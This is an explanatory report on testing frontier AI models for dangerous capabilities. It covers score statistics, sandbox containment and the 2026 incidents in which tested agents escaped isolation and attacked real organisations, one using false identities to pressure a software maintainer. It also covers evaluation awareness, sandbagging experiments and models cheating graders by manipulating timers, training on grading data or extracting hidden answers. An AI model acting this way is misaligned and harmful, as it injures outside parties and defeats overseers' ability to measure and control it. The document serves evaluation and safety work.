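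The formula assumes the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 questions cover ten experiments, with ten questions on each, and that the model answers either all ten questions on an experiment correctly or none of them. The test then contains only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error rises to √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 14.5 points. Miller found an increase of this size in real data, where allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test.

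Repeating a question reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding a new question does. AISI usually runs each task ten times, which averages out random variation in the model's performance on that task but not the variation that comes from which tasks the testers happened to choose. In a simple case that Miller works through, even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error).

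The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and is unreliable on small tests. If a model fails all 20 questions, p is zero, so the standard error is zero and the result looks certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small tests and found that intervals based on this formula are usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which give an upper limit of about 16% for zero successes in 20 attempts.

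Medicine has a quicker rule for zero successes. After n failures in a row, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, or about 3% after 100 failures. The rule works because a model that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of failing n times in a row, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this rule for samples larger than 30 and warns against treating zero observed events as proof of safety. A 3% success rate can still be dangerous. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, although they also need to recognise which attempt worked.

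Small samples affect uplift trials most because participants cost far more than questions. In the earlier hypothetical trial, 30 of 100 novices succeeded with the best existing model and 35 of 100 with a new one. The 95% interval for that 5-point gain runs from −8 to +18 points, so the new model might help substantially or not at all. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from −24 to +34. Each group would need nearly 700 people for the interval around a 5-point gain to exclude zero. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" from a small trial therefore tells readers very little unless it also publishes the interval.

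### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

A failed test can rule a capability out only if a model that had the capability would probably have passed, so easy tests are best for ruling capabilities out. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example, a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only slight evidence that the model has that skill, so the model needs further testing. To rule a capability in, evaluators need a test that is hard and realistic enough that a model without the capability would fail.

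Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. The paper concerns harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to ability. If a capable model passes a task 90% of the time and an incapable one passes it 10% of the time, the incapable model is nine times as likely to fail, so even one failure is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. If the incapable model passes a different task 85% of the time, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure on the first task.

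Clean results are also weak evidence about rare events. In another of Kaur's examples, evaluators want to know whether a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. If both rates were equally likely at the start, then after 520 attempts with no harmful output, the lower rate is only 1.3 times as likely as the higher one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers applied similar reasoning to Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that its models were unable to scheme, or covertly work against their developers. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. On situational awareness, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the specific behaviours the tests measure,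 which is much weaker than the claim that the models are unable to scheme.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer tell them apart or rule anything out. The troubleshooting test in the example above was useful while models scored 45%. Once every new model scores 90%, a developer can no longer use it to argue that a model lacks the skill. The high scores don't establish a danger either, because the test was always easier than the real work. Something similar has happened to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) troubleshooting questions. A model first outperformed human experts on them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did so.

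A test can be saturated before scores get close to 100%. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that scores on several biology question sets levelled off well below that, which suggests the tests contain errors. Readers may mistake such a plateau for a limit on the models' ability.

Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the new test takes more expertise to write and will saturate in turn. Otherwise they must use red teaming and uplift trials, or treat the model as if it had the capability, as Anthropic does for known biological and chemical weapons. Testing therefore tends to become slower and more expensive as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies using test scores to show legal compliance should disclose each test's age, whether it is saturated, and whether anyone has checked for its questions in the training data. These disclosures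 would help outsiders spot tests that no longer give useful results.

### Combining results into one profile

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an early example of a full testing programme. The programme put the proposals of Shevlane and colleagues into practice with tests of cyberattack, self-proliferation and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation). The Frontier Model Forum cites it as an example of maximal capability evaluation, in which testers use every suitable tool to find the upper limit of a model's ability before the developer adds safeguards. Models have since improved quickly at self-proliferation. On 11 self-replication tasks, the UK AI Security Institute recorded a success rate below 5% for the best model of early 2023 and above 60% for two models by the summer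 of 2025.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, object that a regulator can't compare models by combining the separate measurements such programmes report. Their framework puts every model through three tests under one set of rules. For chemistry and biology, the first test measures knowledge with 3,773 multiple-choice questions. In the second, an automated attacker works through 298 scenarios, pressing the model for up to five rounds in each. The third asks 200 open-ended questions and records how often the model complies and how usable its answers are. The researchers report the results side by side and don't add them up, because they are in different units.

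They tested 12 commercial models, and the results show that a single score can hide large differences in behaviour. In the third test, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with every question, and its answers had an average severity of 69.6 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, but the rest had an average severity of 77.1. Multiplying severity by the rate of compliance gives almost the same score for both models, 69.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

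The profile mixes ability with safeguards, which limits its use in judging a capability threshold. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly the same on knowledge, but 90 and 60 respectively on resisting the attacker. Much of that gap seems to come from a filter outside the model, since about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4's replies were empty and counted as successful refusals. In scenarios with at least one visible reply, it scored 73. The AI judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher, so Jin and colleagues use its scores only to rank models.

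Only 304 of the knowledge test's questions concern specific hazards, and most of the others cover general science. In a smaller trial on cyberattack, three older models scored between 98.7% and 100% on 75 public questions, so that part of the profile was already saturated. The framework also excludes physical laboratory work and long tasks done by agents. It can help a regulator compare how products respond to misuse, but not determine whether a novice with one of these models would succeed in a laboratory.

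## Keeping the tested model contained

Long tasks with real tools give evaluators some of their best evidence about an AI agent, but these tests can cause harm. To find the limit of a model's ability, evaluators turn off the filters that would block an attack, let the model run code and sometimes connect it to the internet. The model's safety training may also be unfinished. If the model goes beyond its task, it may affect people who never agreed to take part in a test.

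The main protection is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's actions take effect. AISI warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, that models become harder to test safely as they become more capable. A sandbox that contained earlier models may therefore fail to contain a more capable one.

Cyber tests are especially risky. As Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even very rare behaviour will turn up. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for unauthorised access to real systems, it found three incidents. If each incident was in a single transcript, the rate was one in 47,000, and someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance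 of finding an incident.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a very difficult cybersecurity test on several models, with weaker safeguards than its products have. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the trouble. Its agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, and some private test data ended up in a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were not affected.

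Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems, and its investigators connected the two events the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It could have acted much sooner, because in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the affected service. The people leading that response did not know how significant the messages were, so the tests resumed.

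The design of the test contributed to the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

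OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

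### Tests connected to the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations during tests run with Irregular, an outside testing company. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. Their instructions told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic suspects that they interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing this.

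In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed since January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

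AISI's evaluators ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were careful rather than because of a technical barrier.

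Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had everything they needed.

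It is unclear whether the agents knew they were affecting real people. In August, AISI described the evidence as mixed and said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was outside testing. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up investigation into why Mythos 5 attacked the software project, and Anthropic released its own analysis of the model's behaviour, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

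Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

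Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins it reported earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The evidence suggests that the summer's incidents were not a publicity stunt to show off powerful models, as some commentators suspected, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service. Hugging Face reported an intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted causing it, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell. The incidents also delayed the companies' own research.

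### What evaluators changed

All three organisations restricted internet access. OpenAI built offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. AISI's cyber tests previously had internet access as standard, but it now requires its evaluators to justify a connection.

An environment designed to be offline can still have a way out, so OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, OpenAI reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Anthropic asks its outside testers to run a similar check before each evaluation. The testers have the model try to escape, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox,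 and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. Close human supervision is essential because the model might not report an escape.

Evaluators also began to monitor tests while they run. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Anthropic's new monitor checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, the most severe alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

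Changes to the tasks should give models fewer reasons to stray. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable and to state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be false. AISI had given its agents no such instruction because it thought models with alignment training did not need one.

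Instructions can help a great deal. When OpenAI repeated its test with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But a hundredfold reduction may still leave some incidents in a test run thousands of times, and a model's own doubts may not stop it. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, therefore warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

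Evaluators paused some tests while they made these changes. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening network controls, adding live monitoring and revising how it designs tests. The NCSC supported this work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside evaluators and, briefly, its own cyber tests. Both had resumed by 31 August.

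OpenAI also paused training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, but frontier training had resumed by late October. The company also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It admits that such documents cannot yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

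### The cost of a sealed test

Real attackers can look up newly published software flaws, download tools and read about the people they want to deceive. A model in a sealed sandbox can do none of this, so a low score may understate its value to an attacker. AISI allowed internet access for this reason. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

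An open connection can also make the results less reliable. The agents in OpenAI's test worked out answers from the test's published code, and a high score obtained that way is weak evidence that a model can find and exploit a flaw. A sealed test may therefore measure that skill more reliably while simulating an attack less realistically.

The lack of internet access matters mainly when a model fails a test. If a model reaches a worrying level offline, that is enough to conclude that it has the ability. If it fails, evaluators have to ask whether it lacked the skill or something an attacker would have had. They can add some of what was missing to the sandbox, such as software and documentation, and run the test again.

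When a test needs a live connection, Anthropic and the outside evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. AISI is building controls that can permit some connections and block others, hoping to keep tests as realistic as it safely can. Neither approach removes the trade-off between realism and safety. There is good reason to make offline testing the default, because evaluators can report the uncertainty it adds to a score, whereas a test with a live connection may harm people outside it.

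### Questions to ask about containment

Evaluators who publish an evaluation of a model with tools should answer most of these questions, though they may reasonably withhold details that would help someone bypass a sandbox.

- Could the model reach the internet, and how did the evaluators know? A check before each evaluation is better evidence than a description of the intended set-up.
- Which safeguards did the evaluators turn off, and what limits did they put around the model instead?
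- Has anyone tried to break out of this sandbox using a model at least as capable as the one under test?
- Did the evaluators confirm that the model could solve each task by the intended route, and did they tell it what was out of bounds?
- What monitored the runs as they happened, and could it block an action or only report it?
- How many transcripts did someone review afterwards, and by what method? "We found no incidents" means little if the reviewers read a small sample.
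- How did the evaluators score runs in which the model cheated, or which a monitor cut short? Counting a stopped run as an ordinary failure could make the model look less capable than it is.
- Who had the authority to stop the tests, and what did they require before restarting?
- If the model affected anyone outside the test, how soon did the evaluators find out and tell them?

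## Measuring a model's full ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators gave it a poor chance, for example by testing a version that refuses the task, leaving out a tool it needed or stopping it too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares testing a model under a tight computing limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

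Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time and further training. It matters most when a developer wants to show that a model is below a capability threshold, because that argument relies on the model failing tests, and careless testing produces many failures. The developer also has a commercial reason to accept a low score. An attacker can keep improving their own set-up for months after the evaluation ends.

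### Versions, tools and scaffolds

Evaluators get around refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic ran its automated biology and chemistry tests of Claude Mythos Preview on a helpful-only version and on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. It reported the highest score any of them achieved on each test. Its tests of AI research rarely provoke refusals, so the ordinary version was good enough for those.

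Reporting the highest score among several snapshots of a model guards against relying on one that happens to do badly, but chance inflates that score. Suppose five snapshots would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. On a 100-question test, the best of the five will score about 66% on average. This error makes the model look slightly more dangerous than it is, which is safer than underestimating the danger.

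Expert red teaming and uplift trials take too long to leave until the final model is ready, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It used automated tests to check that this version's relevant abilities were comparable to the released model's. But Anthropic says that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most objective tests, and a saturated test can't show that a later snapshot is more capable than an earlier one.

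The choice of scaffold can greatly change a result. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, which involves making a piece of code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the model from under eight hours to over 40. With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 also beat the 399-fold speedup that the newer Mythos Preview reached with the standard one, so anyone comparing two models needs to know that the evaluators used the same scaffold for both.

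Testing mistakes can also lower scores. Anthropic discovered that a bug in its test software had limited context to 200,000 tokens, even for models that could handle a million. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the context is everything the model can take into account at once. Anthropic repeated the tests for Opus 4.6 and corrected its scores, which did not change any earlier decisions about risk. The company acknowledged more generally that it had found oversights late in its process that could have led it to underestimate its models.

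Evaluators often find such problems only by reading what the model did. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that an average pass rate, used alone, can hide important differences. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI's researchers reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use. Either can appear in the results as an ordinary failure.

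Trials with people can also understate a model's ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology trial in which teams using Claude Mythos 5.2 reported "significant operational issues". Anthropic traced these issues to particular products and tools and said they did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. A determined group might fix such problems quickly, so a developer should not count them as obstacles to an attack.

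### Computing budget and repeated attempts

Models do better on many hard tasks when they can work longer. Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work by setting a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes during an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues, mainly at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of difficult tasks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of context and submit up to 999 answers.

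The benefit of a larger token budget depended heavily on the subject. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added less than half a point. Scores on two software tests also rose little, but the usual budgets for those tests were already large.

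Cyber tasks are among those that benefit from larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI data in which ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget on its cyber tests raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Measuring high scores therefore takes a lot of tokens. If each doubling adds 3 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 40 million adds 12 points, and another 12 points would take 640 million.

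A fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that recent leading models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. Measured progress over the past year was also about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

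Repeated attempts help too, since a model that usually fails a task may still solve it once. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit within one attempt, scores rose by from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from runs in which the software showed the model whether each answer was right. Resubmission added 25 points in those runs and 9 points in the others.

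Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer system can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again within seconds, while someone following a biological protocol may wait weeks to learn that it failed and may never find out which step went wrong. Evaluators should therefore allow many attempts with feedback in cyber tests, but the same set-up would overstate a novice's chances of succeeding in a laboratory.

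Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public comparison of agents at $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or about $2 each, but some single evaluations cost thousands of times more than others. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones and to find the smallest budget that is still informative. In the meantime, McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores at different budgets, which shows what almost anyone could achieve as well as what a well-funded group could. As tokens become cheaper, more people will be able to afford the abilities that now require a large budget.

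### Evaluation awareness

Better tools and larger budgets don't help if the model itself distorts the result. A model may do so when it recognizes that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues set out research priorities on behalf of more than 100 contributors and listed evaluation awareness among the tendencies that now make safety testing difficult in practice.

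Models can often recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance. The evidence is mixed on how much this awareness changes behaviour. Schoen and colleagues added or removed a model's thoughts about being tested, and this changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with open-weight models and found at most a small effect on the models' answers.

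A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. It applied the tool to automated audits, in which another AI system puts the model into invented situations to see how it behaves. About 83% of the model's turns showed no awareness of a test, 9% were unclear and 8% showed some, most of it unspoken. In a sample of real programming sessions inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness. So the model did not suspect a test everywhere, although Anthropic notes that real work with higher stakes might trigger more false suspicion.

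Anthropic tested whether awareness of being audited mattered by suppressing the internal activity associated with it in an earlier version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest change was in willingness to help with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Some of the model's good behaviour in audits therefore probably depended on recognising them. This evidence is limited because the translation tool can invent details and its results agreed only weakly with those of a second method.

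These experiments concern how a model tends to behave, while a capability test measures what it can do. Knowing that it is being tested does not by itself lower a model's capability score, since the model would also need a reason to hold back. That knowledge can also raise the score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, guessed which test it was taking and found a way around it, helped by the same skill the test was meant to measure.

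*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that models may also behave worse in tests because they conclude that their actions have no real consequences. Anthropic suspects a similar belief contributed to its models' 2026 break-ins. So evaluators can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming it always makes the model look safer.

Training can also make test results harder to interpret. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme and saw less covert behaviour, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Realistic tests and checks of a model's internal activity reduce this uncertainty, but neither can establish that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

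### Sandbagging

A model might sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, either to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring or because someone had trained it to. The failure would look ordinary to evaluators, and the developer might then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest to test whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models still had the hidden ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could add harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to any of the five models to confuse investigators. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how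 the first team had trained them.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

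Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Demonstrations from other tasks did not remove sandbagging, and neither did training the models not to refuse, so a helpful-only model could still be sandbagging.

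Removing sandbagging matters more to a developer than detecting it. Giving every model some training on the test task makes its score more informative, whether or not it was sandbagging. But Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full ability than models that sandbag without being trained to. Their tests also had clear right answers. Evaluators would find it harder to write a correct demonstration for an open-ended task, such as planning a new weapon, and writing one would itself be hazardous. The contest involved one team of investigators and a handful of models, so its results do not give a general detection rate.

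Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Mythos Preview by sampling 1,000 transcripts of its dangerous capability tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each one for refusals, deliberate errors and similar signs, and a researcher read the 20 it rated most suspicious. Only one showed possible sandbagging. In that transcript, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a forecasting task and could have submitted almost perfect predictions, but it submitted less accurate ones to hide how it had got the result and look less like it was cheating. Its score was still far above the pass mark.

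In four of the other transcripts, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse answer, which in some cases scored zero. Honest behaviour can therefore also make a model look less capable.

This check would probably have caught a model that openly reasoned about failing on purpose. It provides little evidence about whether a model was underperforming without showing it, because a researcher read only what Sonnet 4.6 had flagged. Anthropic lists sandbagging as a remaining risk in some of its tests because it had not trained the model on those specific tasks.

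### Cheating on the task

A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the rules instead of solving the task as intended. Cheating inflates the model's score. Anthropic found two new forms of it in its tests of Mythos Preview. In one task, the model had to speed up the training of a language model. The timer covered only part of the program, so the model moved the real work outside that part, leaving almost nothing to time. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grading software would use to mark its predictions and trained its forecasting model on that data.

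Anthropic used software to check every transcript from these tests for cheating, refusals and technical faults. The company excluded every affected run from its final scores, and people reviewed each run that set a top score. Excluding runs is reasonable because Anthropic reports the best result on each task, so one run without cheating is enough to show what the model can do. The approach works less well for an average score, or for a task on which the model cheats almost every time.

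METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

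| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each way of scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

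OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), according to R&D World. METR was partly reassured that the cheating was so obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

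Evaluators can reduce cheating by fixing the task flaws that models exploit and stating the rules clearly. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. Monitors and human reviewers can find many of the remaining cases, but the true rate of cheating may be higher than the rate they detect. When a model cheats, evaluators can repair the task and run it again. The new run provides better evidence than the original, however the original is counted.

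### Whether a score is a lower bound

Many evaluators treat a test score as a lower bound on ability, since better elicitation could only raise it. AISI does so whenever scores are still rising with the token budget at the end of a test. The evidence on scaffolds and budgets supports this view, as does the record of evaluators' own mistakes. But this view assumes that every success is genuine and that success on the test means success at the real task.

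Cheating breaks the first assumption, and the way evaluators pick results can break it too. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. In runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests when they counted only the first or last submission. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who can't recognise the good answer would not get the benefit the higher score implies, although a small pilot suggested that another AI model could often identify it.

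Models can select lucky results too. While speeding up some code at Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a favourable measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time, though its notes listed the typical time as about 7.58.

The second assumption is weakest for work that a computer can't mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on AI research abilities, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are worse than one would expect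 from coding scores alone.

Poor elicitation could explain some of these failures, but probably not all of them. Anthropic had several full-time staff work for months on its models' habits of making strange choices and giving wrong answers to direct questions. It does not believe that better elicitation or more persistent feedback would generally fix these habits.

Apart from luck, a score from an honest, correctly marked run is therefore close to a lower bound on what the model can do on that test. The model may do worse in the world, where tasks are less tidy and nobody supplies the right answer. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to rule out poor elicitation, while a critic who cites a high score as evidence of danger has to show that the test resembles the real task. If neither can do so, the developer should lean towards the higher estimate, because removing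 unnecessary safeguards is easier than recalling a dangerous model.

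## Testing for help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 using expert ratings, written plans and automated tasks, but no laboratory work. The assessment is a good worked example because Anthropic published, for each test, the result it would treat as a notable sign of danger. The tests addressed two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

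### The expert panel

More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, questioned the model about every stage of a hypothetical attack far more harmful than COVID-19. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons did the same for a chemical attack with over 3,000 casualties.

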